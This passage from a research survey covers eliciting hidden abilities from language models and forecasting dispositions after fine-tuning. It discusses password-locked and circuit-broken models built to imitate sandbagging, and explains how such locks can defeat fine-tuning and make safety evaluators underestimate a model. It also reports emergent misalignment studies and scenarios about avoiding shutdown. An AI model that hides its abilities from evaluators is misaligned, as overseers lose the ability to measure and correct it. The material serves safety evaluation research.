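Here c is the number of bits needed to encode the program using the model's probabilities, and τ is the program's running time. If each trial takes one second, a 12-bit program takes a little over an hour to find and a 40-bit program about 35,000 years. Gradient-based training is much faster than blind search because each gradient gives a direction in which to change the weights. Even so, Morris and colleagues drew about 90,000 samples in each GSM8K run to set as few as 13 numbers, and repeated the training at seven learning rates with three random seeds.

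Task complexity does not include the training needed to produce the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the size of the finished program, even when producing a mathematics adapter took training on 395,000 examples. Similarly, the single problem used for reinforcement learning in the earlier example would fit in a very short program, but training on it took about 1.9 million samples.

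Once someone has found a short program, though, it is very easy to share. A 26-byte update fits in a text message, and anyone with the same weights and the adapter code can apply it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the difficulty of the search therefore mainly affects how soon someone first finds such a program.

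## What elicitation studies show about hidden ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, sampling or light training. If a developer can't find a short prompt or adapter that brings out an ability, the model may lack it, or the search may have been too weak. To learn how much we can infer from a failed attempt, researchers have hidden abilities in models on purpose and tested which methods recover them. They do this partly because a model might one day deliberately underperform in a safety test, which they call sandbagging.

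### Lower bounds and ceilings

If a model solves 60% of a set of problems with some prompt, it can solve at least about 60% of such problems, even if it does worse with other prompts. But the prompt must not supply the ability itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model possesses an ability if it performs the task well with some "reasonable" prompt. For translating single French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

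Trying many prompts can also produce a high score by luck. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that only guesses scores 25% on average, but the best of 20 prompts would score about 33%. The evaluator should therefore choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure its score on another.

A failure gives an upper bound only if the methods would have worked on a model that had the ability. What a safety evaluator wants to know is the elicitation ceiling, the best score that any method within a stated budget can reach:

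ceiling(B) = max { score(m) : cost(m) ≤ B }

Here m is a method and B is the budget, which has to specify data, compute and access. Someone who can change the weights may reach a higher score than someone who can only send prompts. An evaluator tries only a few of the possible methods, so their best score may be well below the ceiling. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing. This is convenient because the same model works for many tests. The other is to fine-tune a model for each dangerous task.

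Whether training elicits an ability or creates one also depends on how much sampling, search and training is allowed. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" much like Qu's effective support, but with limits on all three rather than on sampling alone. They call training elicitation when it makes behaviours within that support more reliable, and creation when it adds new ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 samples on average. It has about a 6% chance of solving it within 64 samples and a 99% chance within 5,000. Training that makes the solution common would look like creation if the limit were 64 samples and elicitation if it were 5,000.

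### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. Because they knew what each model could do with the password, they could tell when a method had failed to bring out an ability the model had.

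On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is one of four letters, which gives the model at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The locked models also fell short at explaining mistakes in code when they were trained on reference explanations, but came very close to full performance when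 they were trained on explanations from the model they had originally been trained to imitate.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject could restore ability in others. When the researchers locked one model's mathematics and coding abilities behind passwords, fine-tuning on either subject restored performance on both, even when each had its own password. The amount of transfer varied across the subjects in MMLU.

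Reinforcement learning was less reliable. The researchers rewarded correct answers and used methods such as expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best samples. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved anything, so it gave few correct answers to reward. An evaluator who had tried only reinforcement learning could have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics, even though a few demonstrations would have revealed its ability. Fine-tuning on a few answers of intermediate quality before reinforcement learning often helped.

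### When the best method changes

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on password-locked models and on a version designed to be harder to unlock. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

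Le and colleagues then showed that whether steering fails depends on how it is done. They set the model's internal signal along a chosen direction to the value it takes when the model is unlocked, rather than adding a fixed vector. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Their method also recovered at least 94% on two of the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. However, it requires a few recordings of the model's activity while unlocked, which an evaluator may not have.

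Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a hidden ability. Le and colleagues took a password-locked model and added circuit breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal signals when the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, because its accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original model's. Fine-tuning had succeeded on the eleven other models, and someone who relied on that result would have wrongly concluded that this one lacked the ability.

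How answers are scored can also change the result. Le and colleagues tested the new steering method on a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues. The method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the model's preferred answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

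Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several standard methods on models from Hofstätter and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Instruct" means the model had already been instruction-tuned.

| Method | Password-locked base | Circuit-broken base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken instruct |
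|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 55.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 28.2 | 58.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |

Worked examples did much better than either kind of fine-tuning on the password-locked base model, but worse than both on the circuit-broken one. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have put the circuit-broken model at about 27%, although supplying the start of the answer brought it to 61%. Results also varied between runs of the same method. Fine-tuning every weight of the password-locked base model gave scores with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, so a single run could be badly misleading.

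These fine-tuning results are much worse than those of Le and colleagues, who recovered nearly the whole gap on their password-locked models. The difference may come from how firmly each group locked its models, or from the demonstrations and training settings. We can't infer much about how close an evaluator came to the ceiling from the fact that they "tried fine-tuning".

### Two layouts of the same chess game

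A chess experiment with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, shows that the layout of the prompt can matter even after fine-tuning. Researchers gave the model an unfinished game and asked for the next move. One layout put all the moves so far in a single message, in standard notation. The other put each move in a separate message, as if the user and the assistant were playing each other. The researchers measured how often the model made illegal moves and used a chess engine to judge the legal ones.

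Before fine-tuning, small changes to the prompt had large effects. Among prompts that almost always produced something that looked like a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to slightly over 25%. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt, training each copy on the best of several sampled moves.

Fine-tuning largely removed the differences caused by wording. The five copies trained on the single-message layout chose the same move in most positions. But the copies trained on the move-by-move layout still made more illegal moves, and their choices didn't converge in the same way. The layout had a less clear effect on the quality of legal moves. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on the move-by-move layout would have underestimated how reliably GPT-3.5 could follow the rules.

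Fine-tuning results with one prompt layout don't set a limit on results with another, because training gradually changes the model from the behavior each prompt first produces. GPT-3.5 had probably seen many games in standard notation, so the single-message layout may have engaged an existing ability to continue them. With the other layout, training may have improved a weaker way of playing without reaching the stronger one. The researchers did not examine the model's internals to check this. The experiment also doesn't show that the gap is permanent, since more data might have closed it.

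Even the best fine-tuned copy probably did worse than this family of models can do. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version built to continue text, made illegal moves in only about 0.1% to 0.25% of positions without any fine-tuning, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched it.

### Fine-tuning weak models to forecast stronger ones

A model can score no better than chance with worked examples in its prompt and still do well after fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this difference to forecast when an ability would appear in stronger models. On some tasks, models score near chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and then they start to improve. Snell and colleagues call that level the point of emergence. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves this point towards weaker models, and that more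 examples move it further. They describe performance after fine-tuning on D examples as

performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, E(D) is the point of emergence, B is the score before emergence, and A sets how quickly the score rises afterwards. The researchers fit the constants to many fine-tuning runs, then set D to the number of worked examples in a prompt to estimate how low the loss must fall before prompting alone is enough.

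With invented constants k = 0.02, α = 1 and C = 1.75, the point of emergence is a loss of 1.87 after fine-tuning on 500 examples and 1.78 with five examples in the prompt. A model with a loss of 1.85 would score at chance when prompted but above chance after fine-tuning. To score above chance when prompted, a model trained on the same data would need a loss below 1.78.

Snell and colleagues fitted this "emergence law" to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. They also left out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to test how early they could forecast emergence successfully. For MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much pretraining compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K,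 but only 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 nats can be large. When the researchers applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, it predicted emergence at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no larger Llama 2 model existed to test the prediction. They also compared several versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so errors may be larger on new tasks.

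Later work suggests that the same method could give different answers for two runs of the same size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), models that differed only in their random seed often split into those that learned a task and those that failed. A sudden jump with scale can therefore reflect a gradual rise in the share of runs that succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia model, with ten training runs from different random initialisations at each size, and found that some abilities appear abruptly at random times during training. Neither paper tests the emergence law, but if only three runs in ten acquire an ability at a given size, a single predicted point of emergence can't describe them all.

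Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may bring out an ability the weaker model already has or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

When fine-tuning raises a score, the model may have had the ability already or learned it from the examples. The number of examples needed helps distinguish the two. If one demonstration makes a model solve hundreds of different programming problems, it can't have taught the model how to solve each one. More likely, it showed the model what kind of answer was wanted. But needing many examples doesn't prove that training taught something new. The password-locked models needed hundreds of MMLU answers even though they already had the ability.

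The shape of the learning curve can also help distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues use excess description length, the estimate described earlier of how much generally useful information training extracted. When training elicits an ability, they expect this amount per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches one, the amount per example may rise at first, because the model needs to see several parts of the task before it can use them together. If a task has 50 equally common parts, the model needs about 225 random examples on average to see them all. Learning the answer format can hide this rise, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

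A control model that lacks the ability helps separate the two explanations. Suppose fine-tuning on 100 examples raises one model's score from 5% to 60%, while a similar model with no relevant pretraining goes from 5% to 12%. The examples alone probably account for only a small part of the first model's gain. The comparison is weaker if the control model is generally worse at learning, as Qwen1.5 may have been in the LIMO experiment.

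Changing what the same model knows avoids that problem. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then trained it on the target task. The information needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the learning curve changed from the pattern for teaching to the one for eliciting. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments in which prior knowledge of a task causes these patterns. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the few-parameter training described earlier may offer another test.

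Researchers can also leave correct answers out of the training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that methods using no outside labels can match or exceed human supervision on several kinds of task. These gains can't come from answers people supplied, so the model must already have had much of the ability it needed.

Improvement on untrained tasks is another sign that a model already had an ability. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, programming skill reappeared after training on mathematics demonstrations. The demonstrations didn't contain that skill, so the models must already have had it. Transfer is harder to interpret outside such experiments, because a newly learned habit, such as checking intermediate results, could also improve performance on many tasks. An evaluator would have more reason to call the change elicitation if a few narrow examples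 restored several unrelated abilities at once.

### Hidden abilities and weak ones

Researchers train a password-locked model to perform a task well, so the network already contains a good method, and elicitation only has to make the model use it without the password. A base model that is bad at the task may know only some of the steps, or have several unreliable methods. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural abilities may also be less prominent inside the model than the ones they trained, which would make fine-tuning less effective. Reinforcement learning may also be harder with a base model, because their locked models had learned to imitate a weaker model's attempts at the task, some of which were correct.

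The method used to hide an ability also affects how easy it is to restore. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task of applying several functions in sequence. Some models learned the full task before learning the lock that hid it, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, although the total was still small. Le and colleagues found that an internal adjustment that reversed one hiding method could recover almost nothing when the ability had been hidden by another.

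Some locks also seem fragile. Fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised its accuracy on two of Greenblatt and colleagues' four tasks, even though those answers were no better than the ones it already produced. The effect was too small to explain their main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can partly undo such a lock, which a base model that is weak at a task does not have.

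Password-locked models probably make elicitation look easier than it would be for a naturally weak ability. Circuit-broken models may make it look harder, because researchers designed them to resist elicitation. GPT-3.5's chess is closer to the natural case, since nobody deliberately hid the ability. Fine-tuning improved its play within each layout but did not close the gap between layouts.

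## Forecasting changes in dispositions

Dispositions are harder to forecast from samples than abilities, because the base model can usually produce both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour already. Suppose a base model refuses 30% of requests for lock-picking instructions. Raising that rate to 99% takes at least 1.1 nats of KL divergence, and lowering it to 1% takes at least 0.3. Both are small compared with the 8.0 nats needed to raise a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 90%, so rarity doesn't prevent either change. The forecaster has to work out which way training will push the model, including on prompts very unlike the training data.

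### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tested how widely it occurs. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

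Wang and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and personal finance, and gave each set correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. All the wrong answers they tested produced broad misalignment and the correct ones did not, so training on a single subject was not the cause. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure.

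The effect also varies between models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had no safety training and scored 7% before fine-tuning. After SFT on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. When reinforcement learning rewarded bad answers, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest this is because the starting model's behaviour matters more when it trains on its own samples. If so, forecasts of dispositions from samples should work better for reinforcement learning than for SFT, though these experiments cover only two pairs of models.

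Training on a dataset without deliberate errors can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-voted answers produced more misalignment than the highest-voted ones, but both produced some, possibly because any further training on a different kind of text partly erases earlier safety training.

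### Personas learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that the base model has learned to imitate many different characters, or personas, from text by and about all kinds of people. Malicious people write insecure code more often than careful programmers do. Training can therefore make insecure code more probable by making a malicious persona more probable, and that persona also gives malicious answers to other questions. This explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis in that fine-tuning selects something the model learned in pretraining, but the change in behaviour is substantial.

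A simple calculation shows how fine-tuning could make a rare persona dominant. Suppose a base model writes as a careless but well-meaning programmer in 1 text in 100 and as a malicious one in 1 text in 1,000. The careless persona writes insecure code 50% of the time and the malicious one 80%. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, each insecure example would multiply the odds of the malicious persona against the careless one by 1.6. The two would be about equally likely after five examples, and after 20 the malicious persona would be about 1,200 times as likely. Real fine-tuning is messier, but this suggests why a persona's frequency in the base model's samples could be a poor guide to its frequency after training.

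Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on pretraining text and then checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment. The reasoning of the o3-mini models trained on bad answers also sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

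The misalignment was easy to reverse. About 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. One would expect such a quick reversal if training had changed which persona the model used rather than taught it something complicated. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports a pretraining origin. It extracted directions for several traits from early checkpoints of another model, Olmo 3, and these directions could still steer the fully post-trained 7-billion-parameter model.

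A single evil persona does not fully explain the misalignment, though. Several of the ten most influential features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm or satire, and different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched any one feature. The features are also easier to find once someone has a misaligned model to compare with the original. They may still give an early warning during training. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Such a small set of questions can miss rare behaviours, a problem that the extreme-value forecasts described earlier address.

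### What the starting model's answers predict

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a pretrained model's answers and its later misalignment. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on narrow datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice. An AI judge scored the harmlessness of the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the average score for each question with the score on the same question from the pretrained model, which had no post-training.

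The correlation averaged about 0.30, both on 320 questions designed to test for harm and on 1,414 ordinary user questions. That accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. The pretrained model does not follow instructions well and answered in a plain question-and-answer format, which may have weakened the correlation. But even a perfect measurement of the pretrained model could not account for all of the variation, because the same instruction-tuned model ended up with different patterns of scores after training on different datasets.

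The models' internal activity was more informative. Zhang and colleagues recorded it as the models read each question, before the narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, which shows that the starting model contains relevant information. However, the team fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a forecaster would have to do the fine-tuning before using this method.

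### Forecasting from the dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for predictions made before training. Each of its more than 5,000 questions requires estimating the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, seeking power, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy).

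Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one kind of bad behaviour in one field, such as overconfident forecasts in finance. Six contain verified factual answers and should be harmless. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, and in some of these, bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the data. To measure which failure modes actually increased, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, before and after fine-tuning. Each question has four options, exactly one of them misaligned, and each model answered it 20 times. An increase in misaligned answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning usually caused in the same model.

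The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not trained on. The answer was yes for 95 of its 426 forecasting questions. The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen yes question receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

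| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model forecasting its own change | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 frontier models asked directly | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals below | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

The first signal is how often the failure mode appeared in earlier training runs. The second is a score for how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure. An AI auditor samples 100 to 200 examples from the dataset and writes a short report, which another model uses to assign the score. The third is the dataset's highest such score for any failure mode, included because data that strongly teaches one kind of misbehaviour often produces others. The fourth is the model's rate of misaligned answers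 before training. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the four signals into a probability.

When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same signals as the regression, it ranked the questions almost as well, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.206, against 0.134 for the regression. Giving every question a probability of 22%, the overall share of yes answers, would have scored better, at 0.173. A developer could use GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to decide which datasets to inspect first, but its probabilities are too inaccurate to use as estimates of risk.

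### How much each signal contributes

Chen and colleagues refitted the regression with some signals removed. The table also shows how well each version ranks questions about the same failure mode, a task closer to choosing between datasets. The scores for all four signals differ slightly from the headline figure because these versions used less training data.

| Signals used | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within a failure mode |
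|---|---|---|
| Failure mode's past frequency | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Past frequency and model's starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

Removing both dataset signals lowered the overall AUROC from 0.797 to 0.736. Removing only the failure mode's past frequency lowered it more, to 0.655, so past frequency contributed more to the overall score than the dataset signals did. But past frequency is the same for every dataset, so a forecaster has to read the data to tell a risky dataset from a harmless one.

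The model's starting rate of misaligned answers scored 0.410 alone, worse than guessing. It was more useful within a failure mode, where past frequency is constant, so the starting rate must account for the whole rise from 0.500 to 0.700. Unexpectedly, models that began with fewer misaligned answers were more likely to show an increase. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the scoring, which subtracts the starting rate from the final one. The threshold may also contribute, since very stable models need only a tiny increase to exceed their usual drift. A low starting rate is no reason for a developer to worry or to feel reassured.

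This is a serious problem for forecasts from samples alone. A forecaster who doesn't know the dataset must make the same prediction for training on astronomy facts as for training on sycophantic business advice, however many samples they have from the model. The regression has almost the opposite weakness. Three of its four signals don't depend on the model, so it mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for models in general and adjusts only slightly for the particular model.

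The benchmark's labels are also limited because a model can choose the right option on a test and still behave badly in conversation, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, one of the two public post-training collections, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. All four showed smaller increases in misaligned multiple-choice answers than after training on the full set. But in 1,500 simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1's average score for worrying behaviour on a ten-point scale was 2.91 with filtering and 2.95 without, a difference well within the error. Many of the changes are also small. About 15% of the increases that counted as misalignment, excluding those from harmless data, were below one percentage point.

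Every dataset in the benchmark has about 1,000 examples, while a full post-training run may use millions of examples and apply several methods in sequence. The experiments cover only SFT, and most of the 17 models had already been post-trained. They therefore mostly test forecasts of whether a short extra round of fine-tuning will change a finished assistant, which may be easier or harder than forecasting how a base model will turn into one.

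### Predicting the effects of preference data

Preference data is easier to interpret for this purpose because each example contains a chosen response and a rejected one. Training may reinforce any consistent difference between the two, whether or not the developer intended it. In the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, if the reward is a sum of terms for, say, politeness, headings and refusals, each term multiplies a response's probability by its own factor.

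In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to identify these terms before running DPO. They ran the responses in Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, through a sparse autoencoder, grouped related features, and measured which groups were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. The figure was 58% for behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

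These results are much better than any forecast of emergent misalignment, but the task is easier. The researchers sampled answers to prompts from Dolci, so the forecasts did not have to cover unfamiliar situations. The predictions also concern internal features, which someone has to interpret to predict behaviour. Some of these predictions were important. The analysis showed that many of Dolci's preference pairs favour complying with unsafe requests, and DPO did make four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests less often.

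A trait's frequency in the training data does not directly give its frequency after training. In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on a standard set of tests. They altered the SFT data as well as the preference pairs because the original model did not show some of the traits they were testing. DPO has little to amplify if the model almost never produces a behaviour, so the model's samples do matter for forecasting such unusual traits.

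*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, found a similar loss of safety with a different measurement. It followed the model from pretraining through two stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model answered 43,960 requests. Each request set two values against each other, from a list of 265 that included playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. An AI judge decided which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used the results to rank the values, much as chess players are ranked from their games.

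Safety-related values ranked low in the base model. SFT raised them, particularly in its second stage, but DPO lowered them again, and safety was not a high priority in the final model. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because its rewards came only from automatic checks. A forecaster who looked only at the base model would not have predicted this rise and fall, and one who knew only that the training included safety data might have predicted steady improvement. Many of the 265 values moved together because they depend on how readily the model refuses requests, so the study has fewer than 265 independent findings.

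The study also tried to predict the changes from the training data, by measuring how closely the model's internal representation of the data matched its representation of each value. The predicted and actual changes were positively correlated in most cases, and using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. A simpler method that compared only the meaning of the texts often did well, but it failed on a set of buggy code, where the model's own representations gave a moderate correlation. In a related approach, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) adds a dataset's average internal representation to a model that hasn't been trained on that dataset, and uses the model's answers to test questions as the forecast.

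A model's own samples can help predict when training will backfire. Olmo became less safe after training on pairs from a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, even though the chosen response in each pair was safer than the rejected one. The chosen responses were still less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Comparing only the two responses in each pair gave the wrong prediction, and the researchers had a better chance of spotting the problem when they also considered the model's own answers. This check requires only one sample per prompt, taken before training.

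### Dispositions from pretraining text about AI

Some differences between base models survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

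The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with discussion of AI removed, 51% with the negative documents, and 9% with the positive ones. The positive documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 scenarios that they did not cover. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% may have had no strong tendency either way.

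All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on positive documents 9%. The base models' answers correctly predicted which model would be least misaligned after post-training, but not which would be most misaligned. The model trained on negative documents had been the most misaligned base model, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

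This experiment is more favourable to forecasts from base models than the studies of narrow fine-tuning, partly because every model received the same post-training, so a large difference between base models could persist. The post-training may also have had little effect on the choices the researchers measured, because it contained little data about the risks in the scenarios. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, did not use reinforcement learning, and tested choices between two written options rather than actions. They also report that adding positive documents to pretraining did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on narrowly harmful data.
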